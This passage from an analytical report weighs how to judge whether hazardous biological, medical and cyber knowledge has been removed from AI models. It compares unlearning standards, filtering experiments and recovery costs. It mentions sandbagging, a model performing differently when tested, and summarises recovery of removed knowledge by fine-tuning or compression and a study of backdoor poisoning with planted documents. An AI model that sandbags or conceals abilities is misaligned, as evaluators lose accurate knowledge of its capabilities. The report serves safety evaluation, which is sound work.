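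Anyone who has the model's parameters can test for ignorance or measure how much effort it takes to recover the knowledge. Chat access is not enough, since some of the attacks involve further training. The tester also needs points of comparison, which can make the result depend on the training data after all. M₀ is by definition a model with a certain training history, and the "former level" of a filtered model is the score of an otherwise identical unfiltered model, which may not exist.

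A standard can avoid this by fixing both scores in advance. The score from blind guessing would be a poor choice for the ignorance score, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered models, so testers could use one of them as M₀ for the biology in that test. But these models are weaker than other open models of their size, and a stronger model might score higher just by guessing better.

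The data criteria are still useful to a developer who has the data. The developer can plan a removal by counting sources and deleting groups of them, then test the finished model to see whether the plan worked.

### Objections to testing the model

Tests can miss knowledge that a model still has. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst possible behavior, and that other attacks would probably bring out more. OpenAI likewise treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do. It also worries about sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use. If testers can't overcome sandbagging, OpenAI's policy is to assume a conservative upper limit on the model's true score.

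Compressing a model can also bring back hidden knowledge. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the model to four bits per parameter, as people do to run models on cheaper hardware. One likely reason is that unlearning changes many parameters only slightly, and rounding can undo small changes.

Under OpenAI's framework, a compressed version of a model below the "High" capability threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly. There is such a reason when the model is below the threshold only because of unlearning. An ignorance test should therefore cover compressed versions too.

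Mathematical guarantees would be better than tests, but the available ones are narrow. Triantafillou and colleagues note that some methods for erasing a concept from a model's internal representations guarantee success only against a chosen class of predictors, such as linear classifiers. A more complex predictor might still detect the concept.

Measuring how much training a model needs to regain a subject partly addresses the worry about hidden knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite several papers arguing that resistance to many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that a model really lacks an ability. Conversely, if a model regains a subject after much less training than M₀ needs to learn it, it seems reasonable to conclude that the knowledge was probably there all along.

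Measured costs can also overstate the cost of the cheapest attack. The standard requires the cheapest attack to cost at least c, but an experiment that finds a working attack shows only that the cheapest costs no more than the one it found. Experiments can therefore prove that a model fails the standard but not that it passes. Maiwald and colleagues tried only one kind of attack, further training of all the parameters on the removed proteins, and think that cheaper ones may well exist.

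The cost of reversing a removal will also fall as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, a removal that costs $1 million to reverse today would cost about $31,000 in ten years, even without better methods. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. A standard could instead specify the number of computing operations or documents needed, which doesn't depend on prices, but better training methods would reduce that number too. The standard would still need a margin for the years in which people are likely to use the model.

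O'Brien and colleagues think that data may become a bigger obstacle than computing power. Someone who can run a hundred steps of further training can almost certainly run thousands, but a good collection of specialist text might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need experts to assemble. They add that nobody has a good understanding of how the effort put into such a collection relates to its effect.

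Redundant support weakens this protection because when many public documents teach the same thing, an attacker can use whichever are easiest to find. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimates because most of the relevant protein sequences are public, but they caution that leaving it out may not be reasonable for other kinds of data.

### Was the forget set simply too small?

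A defender of the retrain standard can accept the example of the 20 documents and say the forget set was incomplete. The comparison correctly showed that the model would still know the fact without one document. Had the developer named all 20, the retrained model wouldn't know the fact, and the standard would have required the unlearned model not to know it either. The definitions support this reply, since the retrain standard and whole-concept removal are identical when S contains every example of the concept. On this view, the developer needs a better search and can keep the same test.

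This is a good defense when a subject has clear boundaries and someone can list its sources. Protein data come close, because database labels record which organism each sequence came from, and Maiwald and colleagues could use them to find viral proteins. Their widest filter also removed close relatives of those proteins from other organisms. When they excluded only some viruses, a 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly on the excluded families. Most of its ability on a family therefore seems to have come from that family's own sequences, so a forget set of those sequences would be about right.

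Even there, some of the ability came from elsewhere. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins, measured as a correlation with laboratory results. With unfiltered training data, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest. It still rose by 0.071, about a third as much, when the training data contained no sequence labeled as viral, though that fraction is imprecise.

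The defense is much weaker when a model can infer the knowledge from harmless material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry group of AI developers, gives the example of a model that could assist with a harmful synthesis by combining general chemistry with unrelated optimization techniques. A defender could add both subjects to the forget set, but the set would then be mostly ordinary science, and a model retrained without it would be much less useful.

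Some abilities have no natural set of sources, so Triantafillou and colleagues leave abilities like edge detection out of their definition. Troubleshooting may be a similar case for language models. OpenAI's biological tests cover troubleshooting laboratory processes, and a model could probably learn much of that skill from cookery, car repair and software forums, so there would be no larger forget set that a developer had overlooked.

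The defense also means that no result could count against the standard. Nobody can tell whether a forget set is large enough without testing whether the retrained model still contains the fact. If it does, the defender says the set was too small, and otherwise the set was large enough. That test therefore settles the question that matters for safety.

The comparison with a retrained model has one advantage over an ignorance test, in that it also shows what the model should keep. In DUSK, for example, task arithmetic removed many facts found only in the remaining documents, and an ignorance test would not penalize that loss.

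### What safety guidance counts as success

Some recent guidance already describes removal in terms of what the model knows or can do. The Frontier Model Forum groups data filtering and unlearning as "capability limitation", which aims to prevent models from possessing knowledge or abilities that could enable harm. By that description, removal has failed if the model relearns the fact from its retain set, no matter how closely it matches a retrained model.

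The Forum warns that a small amount of further training may reverse unlearning, and that models may work out removed knowledge from related information. It says developers currently rely more on measures that act after deployment. It expects developers to check whether a safeguard reduces risk as much as intended, including how easily people can get around it.

For open-weight models, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes resistance to tampering a key goal. Users can easily disable external safeguards such as content filters, so the paper calls for worst-case assessments of the harm these models could do after malicious further training. This is close to requiring that recovering the removed knowledge take a minimum amount of effort, though someone would still have to choose that minimum.

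OpenAI's framework, by contrast, notes that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. A hosted model can keep hazardous knowledge if the safeguards around it are good enough. OpenAI decides when it needs those safeguards partly by how much the model would help an attacker beyond what was already available.

These thresholds date from April 2025 and may be changing. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the framework, after a model came near its critical threshold for cyberattacks.

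### Added help beyond public sources

On this view, what matters is how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it:

added help = Pr[success with the model and other tools] − Pr[success with the other tools alone]

In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI also requires the risks it tracks most closely to be "net new", meaning that the same outcome wouldn't be possible with existing tools at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker.

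California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers, has a related exclusion. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law's definition of "catastrophic risk" leaves out information that the public can already get in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law also excludes some harms involving a model combined with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute to them.

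There is a good case for this view. If an attacker can read a fact in any university library, removing it from a model may prevent very little harm, and removing all the surrounding science would hurt many legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that a model that gives dangerous help only by searching the web probably adds little, because the user could have done the search. An added-help standard lets developers focus on the knowledge that would make the most difference.

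But added help is itself a but-for test, with the attacker's success as the effect. If 20 websites explain the same procedure, the model may make no difference, so redundancy can satisfy this criterion too. Likewise, if ten AI models offer the same dangerous help, none adds anything to the other nine, and every developer could say that its own model is harmless.

OpenAI and California both limit this problem by excluding current AI models from the comparison. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline, and California doesn't count information from other foundation models. However, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. It can do so only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

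Public facts can also be hard to use. A novice might not find the 20 documents, recognize which ones matter or understand them, whereas a model can combine them and answer follow-up questions. OpenAI's threshold allows for this because it concerns what a person could achieve. California's exclusion concerns information, so how it applies may depend on whether a clear explanation drawn from 20 papers has a "substantially similar form" to the papers.

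Added help is also hard to measure. A score on a proxy test doesn't show how well people would do without the model. Experiments with volunteers could show this, but researchers would have to recreate the conditions of 2021 by keeping one group away from newer AI tools. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's approach covers only threats that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either immediate or irreversible. That would exclude a serious danger that nobody knows how to measure.

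A more basic difficulty with judging a removal by added help is that added help depends on the world outside the model. It can fall to zero because somebody publishes a paper, even though the model's knowledge has not changed. A developer can reasonably use added help to decide which knowledge is worth removing, but finding out whether that knowledge is gone still requires testing the model.

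## Testing the criteria on filtered training data

People who work on unlearning in large language models rarely train the comparison model that the retrain standard requires, but researchers who study data filtering routinely do. They train one model on all the data and another on what remains after filtering, then test both. If the second model still scores well on the subject, the removed documents can't be the reason, because it never trained on them. Either it learned the subject from the remaining documents, directly or by inference, or the test is measuring something other than knowledge.

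The match with A(D ∖ S) isn't exact, because researchers usually make up for the text that the filter removes. Otherwise the model would train on less text and might get worse at everything. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the remaining documents slightly more than once, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic that filtered a larger pool of documents down to the right size. In both cases the filtered model gets some extra harmless text, which seems a small drawback given that it makes the comparison fair.

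Chen and colleagues also have a handy way to express how much knowledge survives a filter:

share kept = (filtered score − chance score) / (unfiltered score − chance score)

A share of 1 means the filter made no difference, and 0 means the filtered model does no better than guessing.

### What a filter left behind in biology

O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from biology papers in the WMDP collection, then searched every training document for those terms. They kept documents with fewer than two of the terms, which made up 91.58% of the main training data. Their strong filter deleted the other 8.42%. A weaker version sent those documents to a classifier, a small model trained on 198,184 labeled documents to tell hazardous topics from ordinary biology, and deleted only what the classifier flagged. Even the combination that used the most computing took less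 than 1% as much as training the model.

Training had a long main stage and a short final stage with more specialist text, and the researchers tried both filters in each. The multiple-choice score covers the 868 questions that models can't easily guess, and the general ability score is an average over four standard tests. All figures are percentages.

| Main-stage filter | Final-stage filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability |
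| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

Chance is 25% on both hazard tests. On cloze questions, all four filtered models score close to chance, so the share kept is about zero. On multiple choice, the share kept is 0.58 with the strong filter and between 0.50 and 0.65 with the others. General ability barely changes, and it rises in three of the four cases.

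Part of the multiple-choice score is probably test-taking skill. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on versions of the biology papers rewritten to be false, the models' scores often rose. False papers shouldn't teach correct facts, and the researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. However, the cloze test can miss partial knowledge, so some real knowledge probably survived the filter, though less than the share of 0.58 suggests.

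Chen and colleagues tested only with multiple choice, and their result is weaker. They filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on related WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, so the share of above-chance accuracy kept was 0.67. Scores for general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, code and prose did not drop significantly. The unfiltered model was barely above chance, so there wasn't much knowledge for the filter to remove.

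They also found that a classifier can score well on a test and still filter poorly. Of the methods they tried, prompting a large model was best at identifying harmful documents in an AI-written test set. But when they added it to the pipeline as a second check, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. This may be because real web documents differ from AI-written ones. They discovered the problem only by training a model on the filtered data.

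### Medical words in other documents

Rathi and Radford tested whether a filter should delete whole documents or only the relevant words. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it from a collection of educational web pages while keeping biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

The document filter deletes any page that a classifier judges to be medical. The token filter keeps the page and acts on individual words or word pieces. In one version, the model still receives the medical words as input but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder also hides those words from the model. Both versions can also catch medical passages in pages that the document filter would keep, such as a passing mention of foodborne illness in a page about growing vegetables in water.

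The filters were compared by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered one. To match the largest model trained with token removal, an unfiltered model would need less than one seven-thousandth of the computing, which is a slowdown of more than 7,000 times for the filtered model. With document filtering, the slowdown was only about 30 times.

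In these experiments, the amount of training data grows in proportion to model size, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, document filtering left the 1.8-billion-parameter model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. Token removal left it about as good as an unfiltered model with 21 million. The smallest model in the experiments had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the curve below that size.

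Rathi and Radford point out that predicting text is also a somewhat unfair test of token filtering, because the filter directly stops the model from practicing that task on medical words. They therefore tested the largest models on questions too. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores did not drop noticeably in other sciences or the humanities, though token filtering lowered biology scores slightly. When the models answered health questions in their own words, the token-filtered model was correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. Document filtering harmed these answers less.

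The gap between the two filters is direct evidence of redundant support. Deleting every medical page still leaves medical sentences throughout the rest of the data, and the model learns from them.

Token filtering uses a classifier that detects words about medicine, but the aim is to remove whatever makes the model better at medicine, and those aren't always the same words. Rathi and Radford expect the filter to miss some influential passages because nothing in them looks medical.

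### Nested filters on viral proteins

Protein models offer a cleaner test because their training data is labeled by organism. These models learn by filling in missing amino acids, much as a language model predicts missing words. Maiwald and colleagues trained them at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using a series of data filters, each removing everything the previous one did and more. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of all entries. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of entries.

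In the 650-million-parameter model, the narrow filter raised the prediction error on viral proteins by 0.102 nats (a unit of error for probabilities), and the widest filter raised it by 0.161. The widest filter therefore had only about 1.6 times the effect, although it removed about 42 times as many entries.

The narrow filter achieved nearly two thirds of the full effect, even though thousands of proteins from other viruses stayed in the data. It should have done very little if those proteins taught the model much the same thing, so the model's skill with human viruses came mostly from the proteins of human viruses.

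The loss varied widely between virus families, however. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the lost ability to fill in viral sequences, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. They were also the only family with a clear loss in predicting the effects of mutations, while two others hardly changed. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering could remove more skill there. A small loss for another family doesn't prove that other sources taught the same knowledge, because the model might have had little skill with that family even without filtering.

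The filters did almost no harm to predictions for non-viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects in these proteins rose by 0.232 with all the training data and by 0.231 with viral data removed.

Some of a model's ability on viral proteins can come from non-viral data. Maiwald and colleagues further trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. Its correlation on held-out viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. Filtering out viral sequences can't prevent a model from learning how mutations work in general, which evidently helps with viruses.

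Each model was trained only once, so small differences between model sizes may be chance. Training also stopped at 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the models whose design was copied, and the filter's effect was still growing when it stopped.

### How redundant is the knowledge?

Filtered models score clearly lower than unfiltered ones, at least in biology and medicine at these model sizes, without losing much of their other abilities. If hazardous knowledge were spread too widely through ordinary text for any practical filter to stop a model from learning it, filtered and unfiltered models should score about the same.

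But the filters that worked were very broad. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out 8.42% of the roughly 410 million documents in the main stage, or about 35 million. The WMDP collection behind their keywords has 24,453 papers, so the filter removed around 1,400 documents for each paper. They didn't train a model with only those papers removed. Such a model would probably know much more than the broadly filtered one.

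The experiment also can't show how many of the 35 million documents mattered. Many were probably harmless pages that happened to contain two technical terms. O'Brien and colleagues released another model whose filter removed only 0.94% of main-stage documents, but they left it out of their comparison of filters. Testing it would add another point to the deletion curve with very little effort.

They suggest that filtering worked better here than it has for toxic language because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness from almost anywhere. If that is right, hazardous facts should be easier to filter out than general skills such as troubleshooting.

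Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduces a larger model's knowledge more, relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, as did Maiwald and colleagues. This is encouraging, but the gap widens only because the unfiltered model improves faster with size. The filtered model also improves, so a large enough one would eventually fail a rule that sets a maximum level of knowledge.

The trend might also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as unresolved, along with whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data. The largest model in any of the three experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than today's best models have.

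### Ignorant models can learn quickly

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one, according to O'Brien (2026). This is strong resistance compared with earlier safeguards.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such training run would cost about $50 for somebody who already had the text. They describe the safeguard as reversible for under $100, which goes slightly beyond the evidence because the run didn't restore the full score. However, a longer run wouldn't cost much more.

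Recovering their own largest protein model for under $80 took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip. No model needed more than about 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of its original training data. Larger models did take more computing to recover, with the 3-billion-parameter model needing three to six times as much as the 650-million-parameter one.

*DETER* (2026) reports that a model with about a billion parameters, trained with medical text filtered out, caught up with an unfiltered model after 100,000 tokens of further training, roughly the length of one novel. The biology models withstood 3,000 times as many tokens.

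The different tests probably explain much of this. *DETER* measures how well a model predicts medical articles, which could improve just from learning their vocabulary and style, whereas answering a question about a specific experiment requires a specific fact. A standard that sets a minimum number of tokens for recovery means little unless it also specifies which score has to recover.

The choice of unit also matters. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less further training as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the shares have different denominators. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more original training, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount.

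The simpler explanation for the filtered models' fast learning is that they lacked the hazardous knowledge, rather than suppressing it, but had already learned English and general biology. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the models' scores on the hazardous topics didn't change. If the knowledge had been present but suppressed, this unrelated training might well have brought some of it back.

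A well-filtered model therefore gives regulators a rough upper limit on how hard deletion alone can make it to recover the knowledge. Better filtering does make recovery harder. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token removal took almost nine times as much further training as undoing document filtering.

A developer can make the knowledge even harder to restore by training the model to learn the subject poorly. *DETER* tests suppression, a method that discourages the model from learning medical knowledge during its original training. The largest suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 21 times as many as the filtered one. That was still only 0.010% of its original training data, and *DETER* cautions that larger models might have enough capacity to retain the knowledge despite suppression.

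### Information supplied in the prompt

A model can use information in its prompt that it didn't learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and tested each model with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed their knowledge of the subject, but they could still understand text about it.

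The researchers got a better result by adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text. Models with both safeguards resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract. But none of the models kept resisting when the researchers both trained them further and supplied a passage.

Under the ignorance criterion, what a model does with supplied text doesn't count against it, because testers have to give the same text to M₀, the model that never learned the subject, and M₀ could read it too. A model can therefore meet the criterion and still greatly help someone who has the right papers.

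O'Brien has changed his mind about his team's 2025 argument that a model adds little when its users could have done the search themselves. He now thinks he relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025. By the autumn of 2026, he was getting "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that ran his experiments around the clock, even though he already knew how to code. Agents that can read hazardous papers might help an attacker in the same way.

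Two safeguards can help while a provider hosts the model, but neither works once anyone can download the parameters. Rathi and Radford expect that a model without built-in knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, which would give monitoring software more to detect. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could also let trusted scientists connect the model to a restricted library.

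### The six criteria applied

| Criterion | Biology text | Medical text | Viral proteins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain standard | Met for whatever the filter removed | Met for whatever the filter removed | Met for whatever the filter removed |
| Whole-concept removal | Unknown, though the filter was broad | Not by document filtering; closer with token filtering | Close, thanks to organism labels |
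| Breaking every sufficient set | Perhaps, judging by cloze | Not by document filtering | No, since non-viral data still helps |
| Responsibility threshold | Nobody measured it | Nobody measured it | Nobody measured it |
| Ignorance level | Near chance on cloze, above it on multiple choice | Near chance on two exams | Some ability remains |
| Minimum recovery cost | More than 300 million tokens, at about $50 | About 100,000 tokens in *DETER*'s experiment | Under $80 |

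Document filtering and token removal get the same verdict under the retrain standard, although one leaves the model with far more medical ability than the other.

Whole-concept removal does better, but the protein results show that it can still leave a model with some of the relevant ability. Maiwald and colleagues came about as close as anyone could to removing every example of a concept, and their model could still predict some effects of viral mutations. A regulator would have to decide whether that remaining ability matters without guidance from the definition of whole-concept removal.

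The table has no row for responsibility because calculating it would mean finding the smallest deletion that removes the knowledge, and each attempt requires training another model. Even with nested filters, Maiwald and colleagues had only four deletions to compare, and they didn't train a version of the largest model for every one.

The ignorance test and recovery cost are the most informative criteria, but they support opposite conclusions. On cloze questions, the biology models appear to have no knowledge of the subject, yet the training run that began to teach it to them cost about as much as a textbook. The cloze result may be enough for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, since users can't retrain it without permission, but recovery cost matters more for an open-weight model.

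### What developers have disclosed

When O'Brien and colleagues published in 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they judged the result.

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI disclosed that it had removed cyber-related material from the training text and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) tasks for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

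If a model with no skill would score near zero on that test, the share kept is about 0.9. The filtered model also beat its predecessor. It is far from ignorant, but Moonshot's goal was instead to avoid releasing a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That goal concerns how much help the model adds beyond what other models can already provide.

Redundant support would predict this small drop. Finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing one, and Moonshot deliberately kept the data that teaches those skills. Anthropic acknowledges the same problem with filtering and with GRAM, its own experimental method, which it hasn't applied to any Claude model. Some abilities with both good and bad uses may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

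Other disclosures describe filters with different purposes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information, and leaves detecting individual harms to future work. A regulator told only that the developers had filtered out "harmful content" might assume the filter covered weapons.

*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, explains that developers of open biological models such as Evo 2 depend more heavily on filtering. Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. According to Maiwald and colleagues, later work improved some of Evo 2's hazardous abilities by training it on the excluded genomes, but nobody knows how capable an unfiltered Evo 2 would have been. Without that comparison, we can't calculate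 what share of the ability removed by filtering the later training restored.

O'Brien now worries that his paper "painted a too rosy picture" and that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models. He considers Moonshot's results weak. Moonshot published scores with and without its measures, which is more than most companies have done, but Baptista's report doesn't say how much data Moonshot removed. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the remaining hacking ability came from documents the filter missed or from ordinary programming.

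## Allow for the sources that were missed

The documents a filter misses can be enough to teach a model everything the developer wanted to keep out. In the 20-document example, the model needs five documents to learn the fact, so a filter that catches 80% of them leaves too few. If 200 documents teach the fact, the same filter leaves 40, and the developer has to catch at least 196 to leave no more than four. For n documents, the developer has to catch a share of at least 1 − 4/n.

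| Documents that teach the fact | Left by a filter that catches 80% | Share the filter has to catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 4 | 80% |
| 200 | 40 | 98% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 99.8% |
| 20,000 | 4,000 | 99.98% |

A filter that barely reaches the required share on average will still fail fairly often. If it has an independent 80% chance of catching each of the 20 documents, it misses five or more 37% of the time.

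Gradual learning makes the requirement stricter. Suppose again that each document the filter misses has a 30% chance of teaching the model the fact. With 200 documents and a filter that catches 98% of them, the model still has about a 70% chance of learning it. A filter that catches 99.8% would lower that to about 11%.

So a filter's catch rate means little unless we know roughly how many sources there were. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that the biology classifier from O'Brien and colleagues' experiments catches 98% of hazardous documents, although only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. In the example with a sharp threshold, a 98% catch rate is just enough for 200 documents and far too low for 2,000.

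### How few documents can affect a large model

A few missed documents may still affect a model, even when the training set is very large. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this with planted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

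If hazardous knowledge behaves the same way, the number of documents needed to teach it to a model stays the same as training sets grow, so filtering gets harder. A training set 20 times as large probably has about 20 times as many documents on a given subject, and a filter with the same catch rate would miss about 20 times as many.

But this evidence comes from planted documents, which all taught the same simple association using a phrase chosen for the purpose. A real hazardous procedure may have many steps, and its sources will describe them differently. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behavior takes more documents. They also found that a planted behavior slowly weakened when they kept training the model on clean text.

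Gu and colleagues found nearly the opposite with invented biographies, which had to make up a large share of the data before a model learned them. The results may differ because thousands of separate biographies compete for a model's limited capacity, whereas a single association takes up very little of it. A hazardous subject probably falls somewhere in between, so leaving 250 documents behind isn't known to be either safe or dangerous.

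### Repairing a model when only some bad data is known

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, turned the problem of missed examples into a test. They suppose that somebody has corrupted part of the training data, and that the developer has found only some of the corrupted examples. If S_m is the set of all corrupted examples and S_f the set the developer has found, the share found is

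α = |S_f| / |S_m|

An unlearning method receives only S_f but has to undo the harm done by all of S_m. Goel and colleagues judge it by the model's accuracy on the kind of input the corruption affects and, separately, on all other input.

The test used image classifiers. In one experiment, 1% of the training images, 500 in all, had a small white patch added and were all given the same wrong label. The trained model then misclassified other images that had the patch. When the developer had found less than 80% of the bad images, retraining without those brought no improvement. Finding 80% still wasn't enough, even though only 100 bad images were left in the data.

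In another experiment, they swapped the labels on half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs. This time, retraining helped steadily more as the developer found more of the bad labels. The patch therefore behaves more like the sharp threshold in the 20-document example, and the swapped labels more like the smooth curve.

When all the corrupted examples are known, retraining without them gives the best result. When some are unknown, Goel and colleagues write, retraining "ceases to be a gold standard", because the retrained model learns the same fault from the examples that were missed.

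Selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the parameters that matter far more to the known bad examples than to the other data, did much better than retraining in the patch experiment. It removed the effect of the patch when the developer had found only 10% of the bad images. But in that experiment it also lowered accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by about nine percentage points, and it did nothing to reduce the effect of the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues found that a few parameters were disproportionately important for the patch, whereas the effect of the swapped labels was spread more evenly across parameters. Knowledge of a whole science is presumably spread out too, so dampening a few parameters seems unlikely to remove it.

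Goel and colleagues assume that the known bad examples are a random sample of all the bad examples, as they would be if a developer carefully checked a random part of the data. Hazardous knowledge is also harder to handle because the documents a filter misses tend to be the ones that look least like those it catches.

Later work has extended the test to developers with even less information. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) describes a method that needs neither the original training data nor the forget set. It uses a small sample of similar corrupted examples to estimate how the corruption changed the model's parameters, then subtracts that change. This would suit a developer who starts from somebody else's model. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) allows for the fact that any further training on the retain set will reintroduce the missed examples. It adds new parameters to the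 model, steers the effect of those examples into them, and then discards the added parameters.

### Filter more aggressively

A developer can also try to miss fewer sources. Rathi and Radford tested how a filter's errors affect its performance on medical text. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of words or word pieces. They made it less accurate by flipping some of its decisions at random, then trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. Small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but once the rate was high, further errors made little difference. This fits the smooth learning curve, on which the first few surviving sources teach the most.

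A poor classifier can still make a good filter if the developer sets it to remove anything that looks even slightly medical. This also removes a lot of harmless text, which makes models of any given size worse at everything. But Rathi and Radford found that with enough scale, aggressively filtered models came close to the best combination of predicting medical text poorly and general text well. Larger models can learn most general material from the harmless text that is left, so more computing in effect makes up for the classifier's mistakes.

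Rough labels were less of a problem for filters that work on individual words. A word-level classifier trained on labels for whole documents or sentences made only a slightly worse filter than one trained on labels for each word. Rathi and Radford also trained a large classifier on the labels produced by a small, weak one. The large classifier did better than the weak one at judging words but worse at judging whole documents.

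### Collect the knowledge in parameters that can be deleted

Shilov and colleagues take a different approach, in which the model trains on the unwanted material but stores what it learns in a part that the developer later deletes. The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (2024), which applied it to a small language model and found that it did especially well when only some of the data had labels. Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. It works as follows:

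1. The developer reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject. In one experiment this was one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units (two kinds of component that process the text).
2. A classifier sorts the training data into examples that are clearly about the subject, examples that clearly aren't, and a large unlabeled remainder.
3. When the model trains on an example about the subject, it uses all its parameters to make predictions, but the training software updates only the reserved ones.
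4. When it trains on a clearly harmless example, the software switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
5. Unlabeled examples go through ordinary training and can update everything.
6. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

Documents that the classifier missed are unlabeled, so training doesn't force their effect into the reserved part of the model. Most of the effect still seems to go there, a tendency that researchers call absorption. Once the reserved part has learned the subject from labeled examples, the model relies on it when reading similar text, and further training strengthens it.

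Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly different texts would change each part of a trained model, without labeling the texts for the software. Text about the unwanted subject changed the reserved parameters much more than the others. The evidence is incomplete because the other parameters received updates of similar size from both kinds of text. The researchers suspect the direction of those updates matters as well as their size.

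#### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

In their first experiment, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. Because they knew the language of every story, they could choose what share of the Spanish ones to hide among the unlabeled examples.

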